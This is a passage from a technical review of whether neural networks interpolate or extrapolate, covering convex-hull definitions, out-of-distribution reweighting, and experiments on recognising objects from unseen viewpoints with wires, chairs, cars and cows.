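### The convex hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new image as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training images and as extrapolation if it doesn't. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. In any number of dimensions, it contains every weighted average of the points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. An image with 1,000 pixels is a point in 1,000 dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the same definition.

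A simple calculation suggests why few new points fall inside the hull when there are many dimensions. If 100 examples have one measurement each, a new example from the same source has about a 2 per cent chance of falling outside their range, which happens when it is the largest or smallest of the 101. If each example has 100 independent measurements, the chance that a new one falls within all 100 ranges is (99/101)^100, or about 14 per cent. The convex hull fills only part of the box formed by these ranges, so the chance of landing in the hull is lower still.

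Balestriero and colleagues state a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. They write that, as d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of N earlier points if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if N is smaller. They credit this to Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, but that theorem instead gives the number of points that can be drawn before any of them lies inside the hull of the rest. This supports the claim that a new point falls outside when N is small, but not the claim that it falls inside when N is large, because a hull can contain one or two of the points and still miss nearly all of the ball.

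Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, find that the hull fills the ball at roughly d^((d+1)/2) points. For points drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the hull captures nearly all new points once it is built from roughly e^(d/2) points. Both results are limits for large d, so the figures below are only rough guides.

| Dimensions | 2^(d/2)/d, as Balestriero and colleagues state it | Needed to fill a ball | Needed for a Gaussian distribution |
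|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 5 × 10¹³ | 22,000 |
| 50 | 670,000 | 2 × 10⁴³ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 1 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁰¹ | 5 × 10²¹ |

The correction strengthens the case for extrapolation, since even more training examples are needed before a new point falls inside their convex hull. By the Gaussian rule, a million examples are enough for about 28 dimensions, whereas an ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528.

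Real images aren't random points in a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three image collections. They cropped each image to a central patch or shrank it, and measured how the share of test images inside the hull changed as they kept more pixel values. The share became negligible well before they had used all the values. They then tested the 512 features that ResNet-18, a network pretrained on ImageNet, computes for each image. With 10 of these features, chosen at random, 90 per cent of ImageNet test photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs. The share was 26 per cent with 20 features and 1 per cent with 30.

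They conclude that networks in current use almost always extrapolate. Since these networks also perform very well, the fact that an input lies outside the hull cannot be a good sign that a network will fail. They call for a better geometrical definition of extrapolation.

### Why averaging pixels does not turn an object

One objection is that pose has only six dimensions, however many pixels the image has. If only yaw varies, pose has just one dimension, so a few training views are enough to enclose a new view.

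The difficulty is that a view can lie between two training views in angle but outside their convex hull in pixels. In the earlier example, two points on a wire object are at x = 1, one at depth 0 and the other at depth 2. Both appear at 1.00 at 0 degrees, and they appear at 0.50 and 2.23 at 60 degrees. The pixel average of these two training images has three faint spots. The view at 30 degrees has spots at 0.87 and 1.87, where both training images are dark. Every weighted average of two dark pixels is dark, so no weighted average of the training images can produce this view.

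Using the coordinates of matched points instead of pixels brings the views closer to the hull, but not into it. Ullman and Basri's formula gives the view at 30 degrees as 0.58 times the first set of coordinates plus 0.58 times the second. These multipliers add up to about 1.15, but those of an average must add up to 1. As the object turns, its views trace a curve that bulges away from the straight line between any two of them. Balestriero and colleagues found the same effect with artificial data in which a single number controlled every example. New examples still fell outside the hull, because the result depended on the smallest flat space that contained the whole curve.

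The hull can also include images that should count as outside the training data. The average of two training images, one of a mug's front and one of its back, is inside the hull by definition, but no mug looks like that from any direction.

A finer classification still depends on the choice of space. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) divides cases outside the hull into extrapolation, which continues in directions along which the training points already differ, and hyperpolation, which moves in a new direction. If the coordinates are yaw and pitch and the training views differ only in yaw, yaw beyond their range is extrapolation and any change in pitch is hyperpolation. This matches the distinction between "extra" and "ortho" views in Bülthoff and Edelman's experiment. In pixel space, however, the view at 30 degrees and the back of the object are both hyperpolation from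 the views at 0 and 60.

### Replies on both sides

The most detailed reply came from Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He begins with two units that have bell-shaped responses, much like those in the view-interpolation network described earlier. In that network, both units respond with 0.61 to the view at 30 degrees. The midpoint between their responses to the two stored views is 0.57 for each unit, the average of 1.00 and 0.14. The middle view therefore lies outside the hull of the responses to the stored views, although nobody would call it extrapolation.

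Bonnasse-Gahot looked for the smaller space behind such responses by training networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 and freezing them. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed the 128 values in the last hidden layer to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstructed them. When the autoencoder used only 4 or 8 numbers, the original network classified images about as accurately from the reconstructed values as from the real ones. In that small space, the vast majority of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. More accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

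The share inside the hull is unsurprising, because most new points fall inside when there are tens of thousands of training images and so few dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues also found about 90 per cent inside with 10 features. The new result is that a handful of dimensions holds nearly everything the classifier uses, at least for small networks and small images. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can create a false impression of interpolation. When they used standard methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions, many corners appeared among the others, even though no corner of the cube lies in the hull of the rest. An autoencoder could have a similar effect, although this one kept the information that the classifier needed.

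Others defended the extrapolation side. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) had already found CIFAR-10 test images outside the training hull, at a distance of about 27 per cent of the hull's diameter, which it described as not too far. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) rejects the idea that this distance is negligible, because a test image has to change significantly to reach the hull, and the changes affect the objects in the image. According to *Over-parameterization* (2022), classification requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space.

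Neither side thinks that being inside the convex hull of the training data predicts whether a network will be right. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training images predicts it better, and that this relation was stronger in more accurate networks. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had described how a point just outside the hull but near several training examples can be easier than a point inside it where examples are sparse. Errors in such sparse regions resemble those that Madan and colleagues found within the training range. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both accounts are probably right, because most predictions are close to interpolation along the curved surface on which real images lie, but are extrapolation by the convex hull definition.

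For rotation in depth, this is a reason to measure distance in pose, or in features that change smoothly with pose. But we can't tell from distance whether the training images contained the information needed for the answer, such as which of two mugs has a logo on its back.

### What a network does far from its data

Some mathematical results describe networks at a great distance from their training examples. They apply to networks of piecewise linear units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Two such units can compute

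f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2. After the bend at 1, nothing changes its direction again, so at x = 100 the output is −98. A larger network has more bends, but always a finite number, and beyond the last one it continues in a straight line. It would therefore continue Armstrong's cosine as a line, which stays at −1 only if the last piece happens to be flat.

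Xu and colleagues showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that the outputs of trained networks of this type quickly approach straight lines in directions leading away from the origin. This makes classifiers overconfident. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, in almost every direction, the stated confidence approaches certainty as the input grows. For example, if the score for "mug" gains 0.1 on the score for "bowl" with every unit of distance, this alone produces a gap of 10 after 100 units, which the network converts into a probability of 99.995 per cent for "mug".

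An unseen side is not far away in this sense. Pixel values have a fixed minimum and maximum, so all images lie in a bounded box, and the back of a mug has the same greys and browns as the front. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) defines extrapolation differently, requiring at least one input value to be larger or smaller than it ever was in training. The back of the mug might not meet that definition at all. The network's function can still have many bends within the box, so its eventual straight-line behaviour does little to limit its answer there.

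### Rare views and absent views

Out-of-distribution generalisation means performance on test data drawn from a different distribution from the training data. Research on it describes the problem in terms of probability. Each kind of view has a probability p_train of appearing in training and a probability p_test of appearing in the test. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that standard guarantees for learning methods assume the two distributions are the same.

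If a view appears in training but less often than in the test, the designers can correct for this by multiplying each training example's error by p_test/p_train, the frequency of its view in the test divided by that view's frequency in training. They could do this if, for example, 10,000 training photographs of mugs included 9,000 fronts, 900 sides and 100 backs, and the test contained equal numbers of each.

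| View | p_train | p_test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Side | 0.09 | 0.33 | 3.7 |
| Back | 0.01 | 0.33 | 33 |

With these weights, the average training error estimates the network's error on the test mixture. The estimate is noisy because a third of it depends on only 100 photographs. By a common rule of thumb, it is about as precise as an estimate from 800 photographs drawn from the test mixture. Reweighting also has less effect on a network that already labels every training image correctly, since there is little error to multiply.

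If the training set contains no backs, the ratio is 0.33 divided by zero, which is undefined, and there is no photograph to apply it to. The designers then have two options. One is to photograph some backs, the usual approach in computer vision. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) describes this as collecting enough data to turn the problem into interpolation.

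The other option is to assume something that connects the absent cases to the ones in the training set. For example, *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that a method can approximate certain functions beyond the region its examples came from, with errors that shrink at a known rate, provided the functions are smooth enough. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption about how the visible front of a mug changes over a few degrees. It doesn't help with a logo on the back, because a logo can start abruptly at any point on the surface. Bilateral symmetry, which Poggio and Vetter used, supplies the missing information for objects that have it.

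### Withholding values and combinations

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested how networks cope with cases that are absent from the training data. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, they trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 methods, on image collections in which a few separate factors, such as shape, colour and position, determine each picture. The models had to report the value of every factor. The researchers used about 30 per cent of the pictures for training and chose which ones to leave out in four ways.

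- In the random split, training and test pictures came from the same distribution.
- The interpolation split withheld scattered values. A robot arm held objects at 40 positions on each of two axes, for example, and training left out the 6th, 16th, 25th and 35th.
- The extrapolation split withheld values at one end, such as the last four arm positions.
- The composition split included every value but withheld some combinations. Training might contain small hearts and large squares, and the test large hearts and small squares.

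The scores below are for ResNet-50 without pretraining. They are R² values multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Pictures | Random | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes (dSprites) | 92.7 | 82.1 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Simple solids in a coloured room (Shapes3D) | 100.0 | 98.8 | 62.8 | 100.0 |
| Computer-generated faces (CelebGlow) | 99.3 | 89.3 | 48.6 | 79.5 |
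| Photographs of objects on a robot arm (MPI3D) | 100.0 | 29.4 | 22.0 | 26.3 |

Interpolation was easier than extrapolation in the first three collections. On the robot photographs it was nearly as hard, even though the missing positions had training positions on both sides. Part of the reason is that a test picture could have several withheld values at once. Schott and colleagues suggest that it was also hard because these pictures show solid objects rotating in depth, so the network has to infer hidden parts from assumptions such as symmetry. Computer-drawn versions of the same scenes gave broadly similar results, so using real photographs was probably not the cause.

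Pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet, which has 21,000 categories, raised ResNet-50's extrapolation score on the robot photographs from 22.0 to 54.1. On the computer-drawn versions, the score fell from 14.9 to 11.2, a change within the variation between training runs. The evidence that pretraining helps is mixed.

When only one factor had a value withheld from training, the networks made most of their errors on that factor and still predicted the others fairly accurately. This is encouraging for recognition, because a system must identify the object but need not judge its angle accurately. But the result applies to test pictures that differ modestly from the training pictures and don't show a whole new side of the object.

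For withheld values, networks usually predicted a value inside the training range, closer to the training average than the true value was. A network trained on arm positions 1 to 36 would tend to report a position in that range when the arm was at 39. Different architectures made similar mistakes. The predictions did not continue in a straight line far beyond the training range, as in the previous theory, presumably because the test pictures had ordinary pixel values.

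### When unseen combinations follow from seen ones

A combination absent from the training data can still be predictable if one knows how its parts combine. Suppose each picture shows a mug on the left and a bottle on the right, against a black background and never overlapping. The brightness of each pixel is then the sum of a contribution from the mug and one from the bottle. If the training data includes a picture with both upright, one with only the mug tilted, and one with only the bottle tilted, the missing picture with both tilted is the second plus the third minus the first.

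Lachapelle and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023). Under certain conditions on the training data, a network that builds images by adding separate contributions can produce combinations it has never seen. Wiedemer and colleagues considered other rules of combination in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023). Their guarantee holds only if the designers know the rule and the training data cover enough of each component's range. These theorems are mainly about producing an image from its factors. A recogniser has to infer the factors from the image, and may fail on an unfamiliar combination even if another network could generate it correctly.

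Addition fails when the mug hides part of the bottle, and it is also the wrong rule for combining an object's identity with its viewpoint. If training shows the fronts of mugs A and B but the back of only B, the additive rule predicts the back of A as the front of A, plus the back of B, minus the front of B. When the two fronts are identical, the prediction is the back of B, including any logo on it, whether or not A has one.

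Poggio and Vetter's linear object classes provide a better rule for some categories, because they describe how the shapes of similar objects change together as the objects turn. A network would have to learn such a rule from objects seen from many sides. Researchers have tested whether networks can do this by withholding some combinations of category and viewpoint from training.

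## How many training views a network needs, and over what range

Designers can also give a network more views of the object itself, instead of relying on other objects to make up for missing views. They must then decide how many views to collect and how far apart to space them. Siddiqui and colleagues tested both choices in 2023, mainly on paperclip objects. Almost every part of these objects is visible from any angle, so unseen surfaces can't explain the failures.

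### Ten thousand bent wires

The researchers generated 10,000 wires, each with 8 corner points joined by straight pieces. A program placed every corner at random near the previous one and rejected wires with very sharp bends or overlapping pieces. It then turned each wire through a full circle about each of three axes, in steps of one degree, and about two axes at once, in steps of 10 degrees. This produced 4,968 pictures per wire, or about 50 million in all. Each network trained on a small selection of them.

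Each wire had its own label, so the task was instance recognition with up to 10,000 possible answers. The main network was a ResNet-18 that started from random weights. All its training views came from rotation about the vertical axis (yaw), while the tests covered yaw, pitch and roll, separately and in pairs. During training, the software cropped pictures at random and flipped some left to right, which is routine but affects several of the results.

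Siddiqui and colleagues report accuracy only in graphs, which are precise enough for comparing conditions but not for quoting percentages.

### From one view to twelve

In the first experiment, the training views were evenly spaced around the circle. The researchers measured how accuracy fell off on either side of a single training view, then copied that curve to each training angle to predict the accuracy of a system that matched each image to its nearest stored view. The network did about as well as predicted with two training views, but with three, four, six or twelve it recognised the angles in between better than predicted.

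Siddiqui and colleagues describe a drastic shift in behaviour as the number of views grows, which the choice of angles may partly explain. Two evenly spaced views are 180 degrees apart, so for a distant wire the second is the mirror image of the first. It adds almost no information about depth, and even linear combination would be of little use with this pair. Random flips had also already given the network the mirror image.

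Flips also complicate the result for three views. Flipping a wire's picture at a yaw of t degrees gives roughly its view at t + 180. The match would be exact for a distant wire, but the camera was close. Training at 0, 120 and 240 degrees is therefore close to training at six evenly spaced angles. With four, six or twelve views, every flipped picture nearly matches the view at an existing training angle, so flips can't explain the good results there.

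### Equal distances, unequal results

In Bülthoff and Edelman's experiment, where people tried to recognise wires, test views outside the training range were often further from the nearest training view than those inside it. Siddiqui and colleagues removed this difference by training a network at −15 and 15 degrees. Test views at 0 and 30 degrees were then both 15 degrees from the nearest training view, but the network did better at 0 degrees, which is inside the training range.

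This excludes a system that uses only the nearest stored view, which is how the researchers characterise Poggio and Edelman's theory, but not one that interpolates between views. In the earlier example with two stored views, the output was twice as large midway between them as it was outside them at the same distance from the nearest view. The ratio is the same for training views at −15 and 15 degrees if every angle in the example is halved, including the width of the response curves.

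### Twenty-one views in a narrow arc

The next experiment raised the number of training views from 2 to 21 but kept them all between −30 and 30 degrees of yaw. Even with 21 views, spaced only 3 degrees apart, the network still failed to recognise the wires outside this range.

Linear combination can calculate a wire's appearance at every yaw angle from just two views. If the stored views are at −30 and 30 degrees, measurement errors would not have prevented this, because the typical error in a predicted position is at most about 1.4 times the error in the stored positions at any yaw. Linear combination should therefore have extrapolated, but the network did not.

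Siddiqui and colleagues still consider linear combination the closest of the classical theories, because they had ruled out nearest-view matching and full three-dimensional reconstruction. View interpolation fits this experiment better, because it predicts failure far beyond the stored views.

With a wider range of training views, the network eventually recognised wires all around the circle. The widest set had seven views from −90 to 90 degrees, which cover half the circle. Mirror images of these views fill the other half at the same 30-degree spacing, so recognising wires there is close to interpolation. This wouldn't work for a solid object, because the mirror image of a chair's front is not a picture of its back.

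### A new axis

After training on twelve views around the vertical axis, with all 10,000 wires, the network still could not recognise wires turned about another axis. A system that had reconstructed each wire in three dimensions would have recognised them. Linear combination would have failed for pitch if it treated horizontal and vertical coordinates separately.

Roll is different because recognizing a rolled object requires no information about depth. The network failed at roll because it had no built-in tolerance of it and its training pictures showed no rolled objects. Adding random in-plane rotations to those pictures improved recognition for roll but not for pitch, so this kind of augmentation can replace extra photographs only for roll.

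### Chairs, dots and other networks

The researchers repeated the experiment with evenly spaced views on up to 5,000 chairs from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models. They removed colour and texture so that the network had to use shape, and gave each chair a random starting orientation. The network again did better than nearest-view matching on the trained axis but poorly on the others.

They also simplified the pictures of the wires. One version showed only the corners, as dots. Another replaced the picture with two lists, one of the corners' horizontal positions and one of the vertical, without indicating which corner was which. The results hardly changed, so the failure on new axes does not come from difficulty finding corners in a picture. Replacing the black background with random landscapes caused more errors, but the pattern of errors stayed similar.

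VGG-11, an older convolutional network, and a vision transformer both behaved much like ResNet-18, although the transformer failed to learn the training task with 1,000 wires. The transformer had been pretrained on ImageNet's larger collection because such networks are hard to train from scratch, so the experiment is weak evidence of what it would learn from these views alone.

Siddiqui and colleagues published the study as a preprint and used only synthetic objects. Photographs of real objects show colour and texture that may remain recognisable over a wider range of angles. The test with up to 21 views in a narrow arc used only paperclips, so it doesn't show how far a network could extrapolate with more ordinary objects.

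### Why would more wires help?

When the network trained on each wire at −60, 0 and 60 degrees, its accuracy on the trained axis rose sharply with the number of wires, even though telling 10,000 wires apart is harder than telling ten apart. The gain was largest between 100 and 260 degrees, where none of the wires had a training view. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the network used what it learned from some objects to recognize others. View interpolation doesn't predict this gain, because it recognizes each object from that object's own stored views.

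An earlier study, *Learning View Generalization Functions* (2007), shows one way such sharing could work. It used 200 random paperclips to estimate how often a feature in one view occurs together with a feature in another. It then applied these estimates to new paperclips, each known from a single view and turned by up to 40 degrees about two axes.

But the 2023 result has other possible causes. Flipped pictures supplied approximate views at 120, 180 and 240 degrees, all within the region where the gain was largest. The network also trained for much longer when there were more wires. With ten wires and three views each, all 30 pictures fit into one batch, so 300 passes through the training set adjust the network about 300 times. With 10,000 wires, the same passes adjust it about 70,000 times. A fairer test would keep the number of adjustments equal and leave out the flips.

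*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) concludes on theoretical grounds that conventional networks have no built-in ability to apply a rotation learned from some classes to others. However, it tested the theory on handwritten digits rotated only in the plane of the image.

Training on other objects can help more when it covers every angle. In *Learning to Generate Chairs, Tables and Cars with Convolutional Networks* (2014), a network learned to draw chairs at angles between its training views. When it trained on eight or fewer views per chair, its drawings were unsatisfactory. When it also trained on other chairs from all angles, one view of a new chair was enough for a reasonable result.

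### Spacing in later studies

Later researchers varied the number or spacing of views on other tasks. Grolleau, Chaouch and colleagues (*MOO*, 2026) generated 1,000 cows with identical bodies and different coat patterns, and pictured each from 128 directions. They trained networks on 500 of the cows, then tested whether the networks, given a picture of one of the remaining 500, could find other pictures of the same cow. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if every picture of the right cow ranks above every picture of any other cow.

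Here each network trained on one range of yaw angles, at all camera heights. The two pictures being compared always came from the same range.

| Training pictures | Right side | Left side | Front | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right side | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Left side | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Front | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Back | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

Front views are hard even for a network trained on them, because they show little of the coat. But that network scored 0.62 on them, while networks trained on side views scored at most 0.17, so the training direction matters a great deal. The high scores across left and right don't show that a network can infer one flank's pattern from the other's, because both pictures in each comparison showed the same flank.

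Another test does require matching opposite flanks of the same cow. With cameras less than 30 degrees above the horizontal and all yaw angles mixed, the best score was 0.42, although the top-ranked picture showed the right cow 99.7 per cent of the time. The network could nearly always find another picture of the same flank but could not reliably find the pictures of the opposite flank, which has different markings.

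Grolleau and colleagues found that training a network on both low and high views of cows helped it match low views to high ones, but made it worse at matching high views to each other. When the network used a low view to search for high views, it scored 0.13 after training on low views alone, 0.25 after training on high views alone and 0.42 after training on both. On comparisons between two high views, adding low views to the training set reduced the score from 0.996 to 0.935. The researchers suggest that the network doesn't learn a geometric model of the cow that would let it handle all heights equally well.

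This experiment doubled the number of pictures when it widened the range, whereas Jia and Appia (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, kept the number fixed. They tested programs that build a three-dimensional scene from photographs and then draw it from new directions. They withheld either every eighth photograph or the same number from a single sector. In ten real scenes, the drawings were worse by an average of 5.8 decibels, or nearly four times the squared error, when the missing photographs were all in one sector. The gap was almost the same on 31 photographs withheld in both conditions, so a harder set of test photographs does not explain it. The comparison separates the effect of spacing from that of quantity, although these programs draw scenes and don't name objects.

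Studies of recognition from several pictures at once support the same conclusion. The review *Deep Models for Multi-View 3D Object Recognition* (2024) reports that pictures from nearly the same direction have the same effect as having only a few pictures. In *Duoduo CLIP* (2024), recognition of 3D models clearly improved as the range of camera heights widened, while raising the maximum number of training pictures per object from four to six increased accuracy by only 0.24 percentage points.

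Robots that choose their movements from camera images also gain most from the first few extra views. In *Efficient Camera Pose Augmentation for View Generalization in Robotic Policy Learning* (2026), the first rendered view added to the training data brought the largest gain, and a fourth added almost nothing. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that an extra training objective improved performance beyond the trained range of camera angles and distances, though not for every kind of camera change. The training objective can therefore affect how far a network extrapolates from the same views.

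### An exception with pretrained features

In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) found successful extrapolation on a different task: judging the direction from which a camera views two spheres. The spheres' centres stayed at the same two pixels as the camera moved, so their positions did not reveal the viewing direction. Ding fitted a linear formula for each of eight pretrained models to estimate this direction from the model's internal features. For camera positions well outside those used for fitting, the average error was only 6 to 8 degrees for seven models and 22 degrees for the eighth.

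A small network that used measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows was just as accurate within the fitted range, but outside it the error rose to 63 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for guessing. So the pretrained features contained information about direction in a form that carried over to new camera positions.

Ding acknowledges that the models may have seen similar viewpoints during pretraining, in which case the formula extrapolated but the models it was built on did not have to. Extrapolation also failed for some shapes whose appearance changes with camera height. Moreover, a system can estimate the direction from which an object is viewed without recognizing the object.

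### Spending a budget of twelve images

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend covering a whole axis before adding more views within a limited range. The table compares three ways of placing the camera when a designer can take only 12 pictures of an object. A direction counts as near if it is within 30 degrees of a training view, which is roughly how far recognition extended from each stored view of a wire in Poggio and Edelman's network.

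| Placement of the 12 views | Largest distance from a training view | Share of all directions that are near |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5.5° of yaw, from −30° to 30° | 150° | 15% |
| Every 30° of yaw, around the full circle | 90° | 48% |
| Spread evenly over the viewing sphere | 37° | 80% |

The paperclip experiments come close to testing the first two rows. When the network was trained on 11 or 13 views within the narrow arc, it failed outside the arc, but when it was trained on 12 views around the circle, it did well between those views. For the third row, the designer would place one camera directly above the object and one directly below. Five more would point down from 27 degrees above the horizontal, spaced 72 degrees apart, and the last five would point up from 27 degrees below it, staggered so that each sits between two of the upper five.

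The best choice depends on the angles from which the object will be seen in use. If a mug always stands on a table, pictures from below are wasted, and the designer should take pictures from other heights instead. If the network only has to recognise the mug as it turns at eye level, the ring is better than the sphere, because every view on the ring is within 15 degrees of a training view.

A few well-placed views show most of an object's surface. *Prompting Image Generators for Training-free Primitive Shape Abstraction* (2026) measured this on 50 objects. Four views in a ring showed 81.6 per cent of the surface, and adding one from above and one from below raised this to 97.5 per cent. Nine views showed 99.1 per cent and sixteen showed 99.8 per cent. After the first six or so, extra views mainly reduce the angles between views.

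*CDSeg* (2026) shows a similar levelling off when a program transfers object labels from pictures to a three-dimensional model of a desk. With 206 views, the program scored 93.4, where 100 is perfect overlap. It still scored about 93 with ten well-spread views, but 89.5 with two and 74.5 with one. The task requires the surface to be visible, but no network has to recognise an object from a new angle, so ten views may not be enough for recognition.

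How widely a designer can space the views depends on how similar the objects are. Rolls and Webb found that VisNet, trained on views 45 degrees apart, did reasonably well between them, but it had only four objects to distinguish. When the 12 cameras are spread evenly over the sphere, neighbouring ones are 63 degrees apart, which may be too far for distinguishing thousands of similar wires. If the designer can't add more pictures, it is better to cover the expected directions closely than to cover every direction too thinly. The designer need not use any of the 12 pictures for shifts, changes of size or roll, because augmentation can supply those.

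## What a network learns about unseen sides from other objects

A designer who can't photograph every object from all sides may still have complete sets of pictures of similar objects. A network trained on forty airplanes from every direction might then recognise another airplane from a direction missing from that airplane's training pictures. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by withholding chosen combinations of object and viewpoint from training. The networks learn something from the other objects, but mostly about changes in view that reveal no new surface.

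### A grid with missing squares

In *On the Capability of Neural Networks to Generalize to Unseen Category-Pose Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) introduce the problem by imagining a network whose training pictures show a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side. They ask whether the network will recognise the Thunderbird from the side.

The researchers arranged each image collection as a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. They set aside one square in every row and every column for testing and trained networks on some of the others. They kept the total number of training images the same, so a network that trained on more combinations had fewer images of each.

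| Collection | Categories | Viewpoints | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Position | Nine handwritten digits | Nine places in the picture | 54,000 |
| MNIST-Scale | Nine handwritten digits | Nine sizes | 54,000 |
| iLab-2M | Six kinds of toy vehicle | Six directions around a turntable | 70,000 |
| Biased-Cars | Five car models | Five 18-degree bands, from front to side | 3,400 |

For this study, the team made Biased-Cars, a set of realistic computer-generated street scenes. The cars vary in colour, distance and lighting, and trees or pedestrians sometimes hide part of them. Because the colours vary, a network can't use them to identify a car's model.

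Each network was trained from random weights to identify both the category and the viewpoint. Its score was the geometric mean of the two accuracies (the square root of their product), so accuracies of 80 and 45 per cent would give a score of 60. Madan and colleagues present the scores in graphs, without exact figures. As the number of training combinations increased, the score on the withheld combinations rose substantially in every collection, while the score on new pictures of combinations used in training fell somewhat.

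Recognition of digits in withheld positions also depended on the architecture. It collapsed when the researchers removed the pooling step at the end of ResNet-18. This agrees with the tests of VGG16 described earlier, in which pooling over all positions provided most of the tolerance to large shifts.

More combinations could have helped only because some of the added angles were close to the withheld one. Madan and colleagues tested this by starting with the angles nearest the withheld one and then adding angles further and further away, and the score still rose.

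The experiment does not establish how much the networks learned from other cars. Every row of the grid had the same number of training squares, so each increase in training combinations also gave the tested car another training angle. In the largest Biased-Cars training set, which had 20 of the 25 combinations, each car lacked only one band. For three of the five cars, the missing band lay between two training bands, and no angle in it was more than 9 degrees from a training angle. For those cars, the test was interpolation in viewing angle, and the test images could show hardly any new surface.

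In a supplementary test, the researchers trained networks on cars seen between the front and the side, then tested them on the same models seen between the side and the back. Networks trained on more combinations did better here too. But no car had appeared from behind in training, so the networks can't have learned what the backs of cars look like. They probably recognised the sides, which are visible in both ranges.

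### Naming the car and naming the angle

Madan and colleagues compared two designs for identifying the car and its angle. In the shared design, one network processed the picture and split only in its last layers, with a branch for each task. In the separate design, each task had its own network. Both designs did well on combinations of car and angle from training, but the separate networks did much better on withheld ones.

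Network size does not explain the difference. A pair of separate networks with one-eighth as many units (the artificial neurons that make up each layer) as a shared network still did substantially better. When the researchers varied the point at which a shared network split, the score fell steadily as the tasks shared more layers.

Their explanation is that the two tasks need opposite kinds of unit, and that a shared network has to provide both. Units that respond to one car model in the same way from every angle help it name the car, while units that respond to one angle in the same way for every model help it name the angle.

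They measured the first kind with two scores. The responses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If p is a unit's average response to the model it prefers and r is its average response to the others, then

selectivity = (p − r)/(p + r).

The second score looks only at the preferred model and compares the angle that gives the highest average response with the angle that gives the lowest:

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest).

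Suppose a unit's response to the Thunderbird ranges from 0.5 to 1.0 across the five angles, with an average of 0.8, and its average response to the other models is 0.2. Its selectivity is 0.6 and its invariance is 0.5. The researchers combined the two by taking the square root of their product, which is about 0.55 here. A unit that responded strongly to the Thunderbird only from the front would score well on selectivity but poorly on invariance, and would not help to recognise the car from the side.

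The typical combined score, like accuracy on withheld combinations, rose with the number of training combinations and was higher in separate networks. The differences were clearer in invariance than in selectivity. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that networks may have other ways to generalise.

### Fifty objects, some of them seen from every side

To find out what a network learns from other objects, an experiment must add views of those objects without adding views of the tested one. *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2025) uses this design.

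Each network learned to tell 50 individual objects apart, so a random guess would be right 2 per cent of the time. The objects were airplanes in some experiments and cars in others. A third set consisted of angular, highly asymmetric figures like those psychologists use to study mental rotation. Between 10 and 40 of the 50 objects appeared in training from all orientations ("fully seen"), while the rest appeared only in a narrow band of orientations ("partially seen"). In one version of the band, an object could turn all the way round one axis, but only about 6 degrees either way around a second and 14 degrees around a third, which covers less than 1 per cent of all possible orientations.

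Every object had 4,000 pictures, for a total of 200,000, regardless of how many objects were fully seen. The pictures of each partially seen object therefore covered a very small range very densely. Cooper and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiment with half as many pictures.

They tested four architectures, all starting from random weights: the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, a vision transformer, and CORnet-S, a convolutional network with feedback loops modelled on the brain. They ran the full set of experiments on ResNet-18 and a smaller set on the others, repeating each experiment five times with a different random choice of fully seen objects each time.

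Accuracy stabilised at 100 per cent on new pictures of orientations from training. Average accuracy on partially seen objects at orientations outside their band rose with the number of fully seen objects, for all three kinds of object and for different choices of band. The partially seen objects had gained no new views, so the improvement must have come from the fully seen ones.

Accuracy varied widely around this average. The researchers divided the space of orientations into small blocks and measured accuracy in each. It was high in some blocks far from the training band and almost zero in others.

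### Which orientations the networks could handle

Cooper and colleagues describe this pattern with a formula based on small rotations, in-plane rotations and rotations that give a similar silhouette. The formula relies on Euler's theorem that any change in orientation is equivalent to a single rotation by some angle φ, between 0 and 180 degrees, about some axis e.

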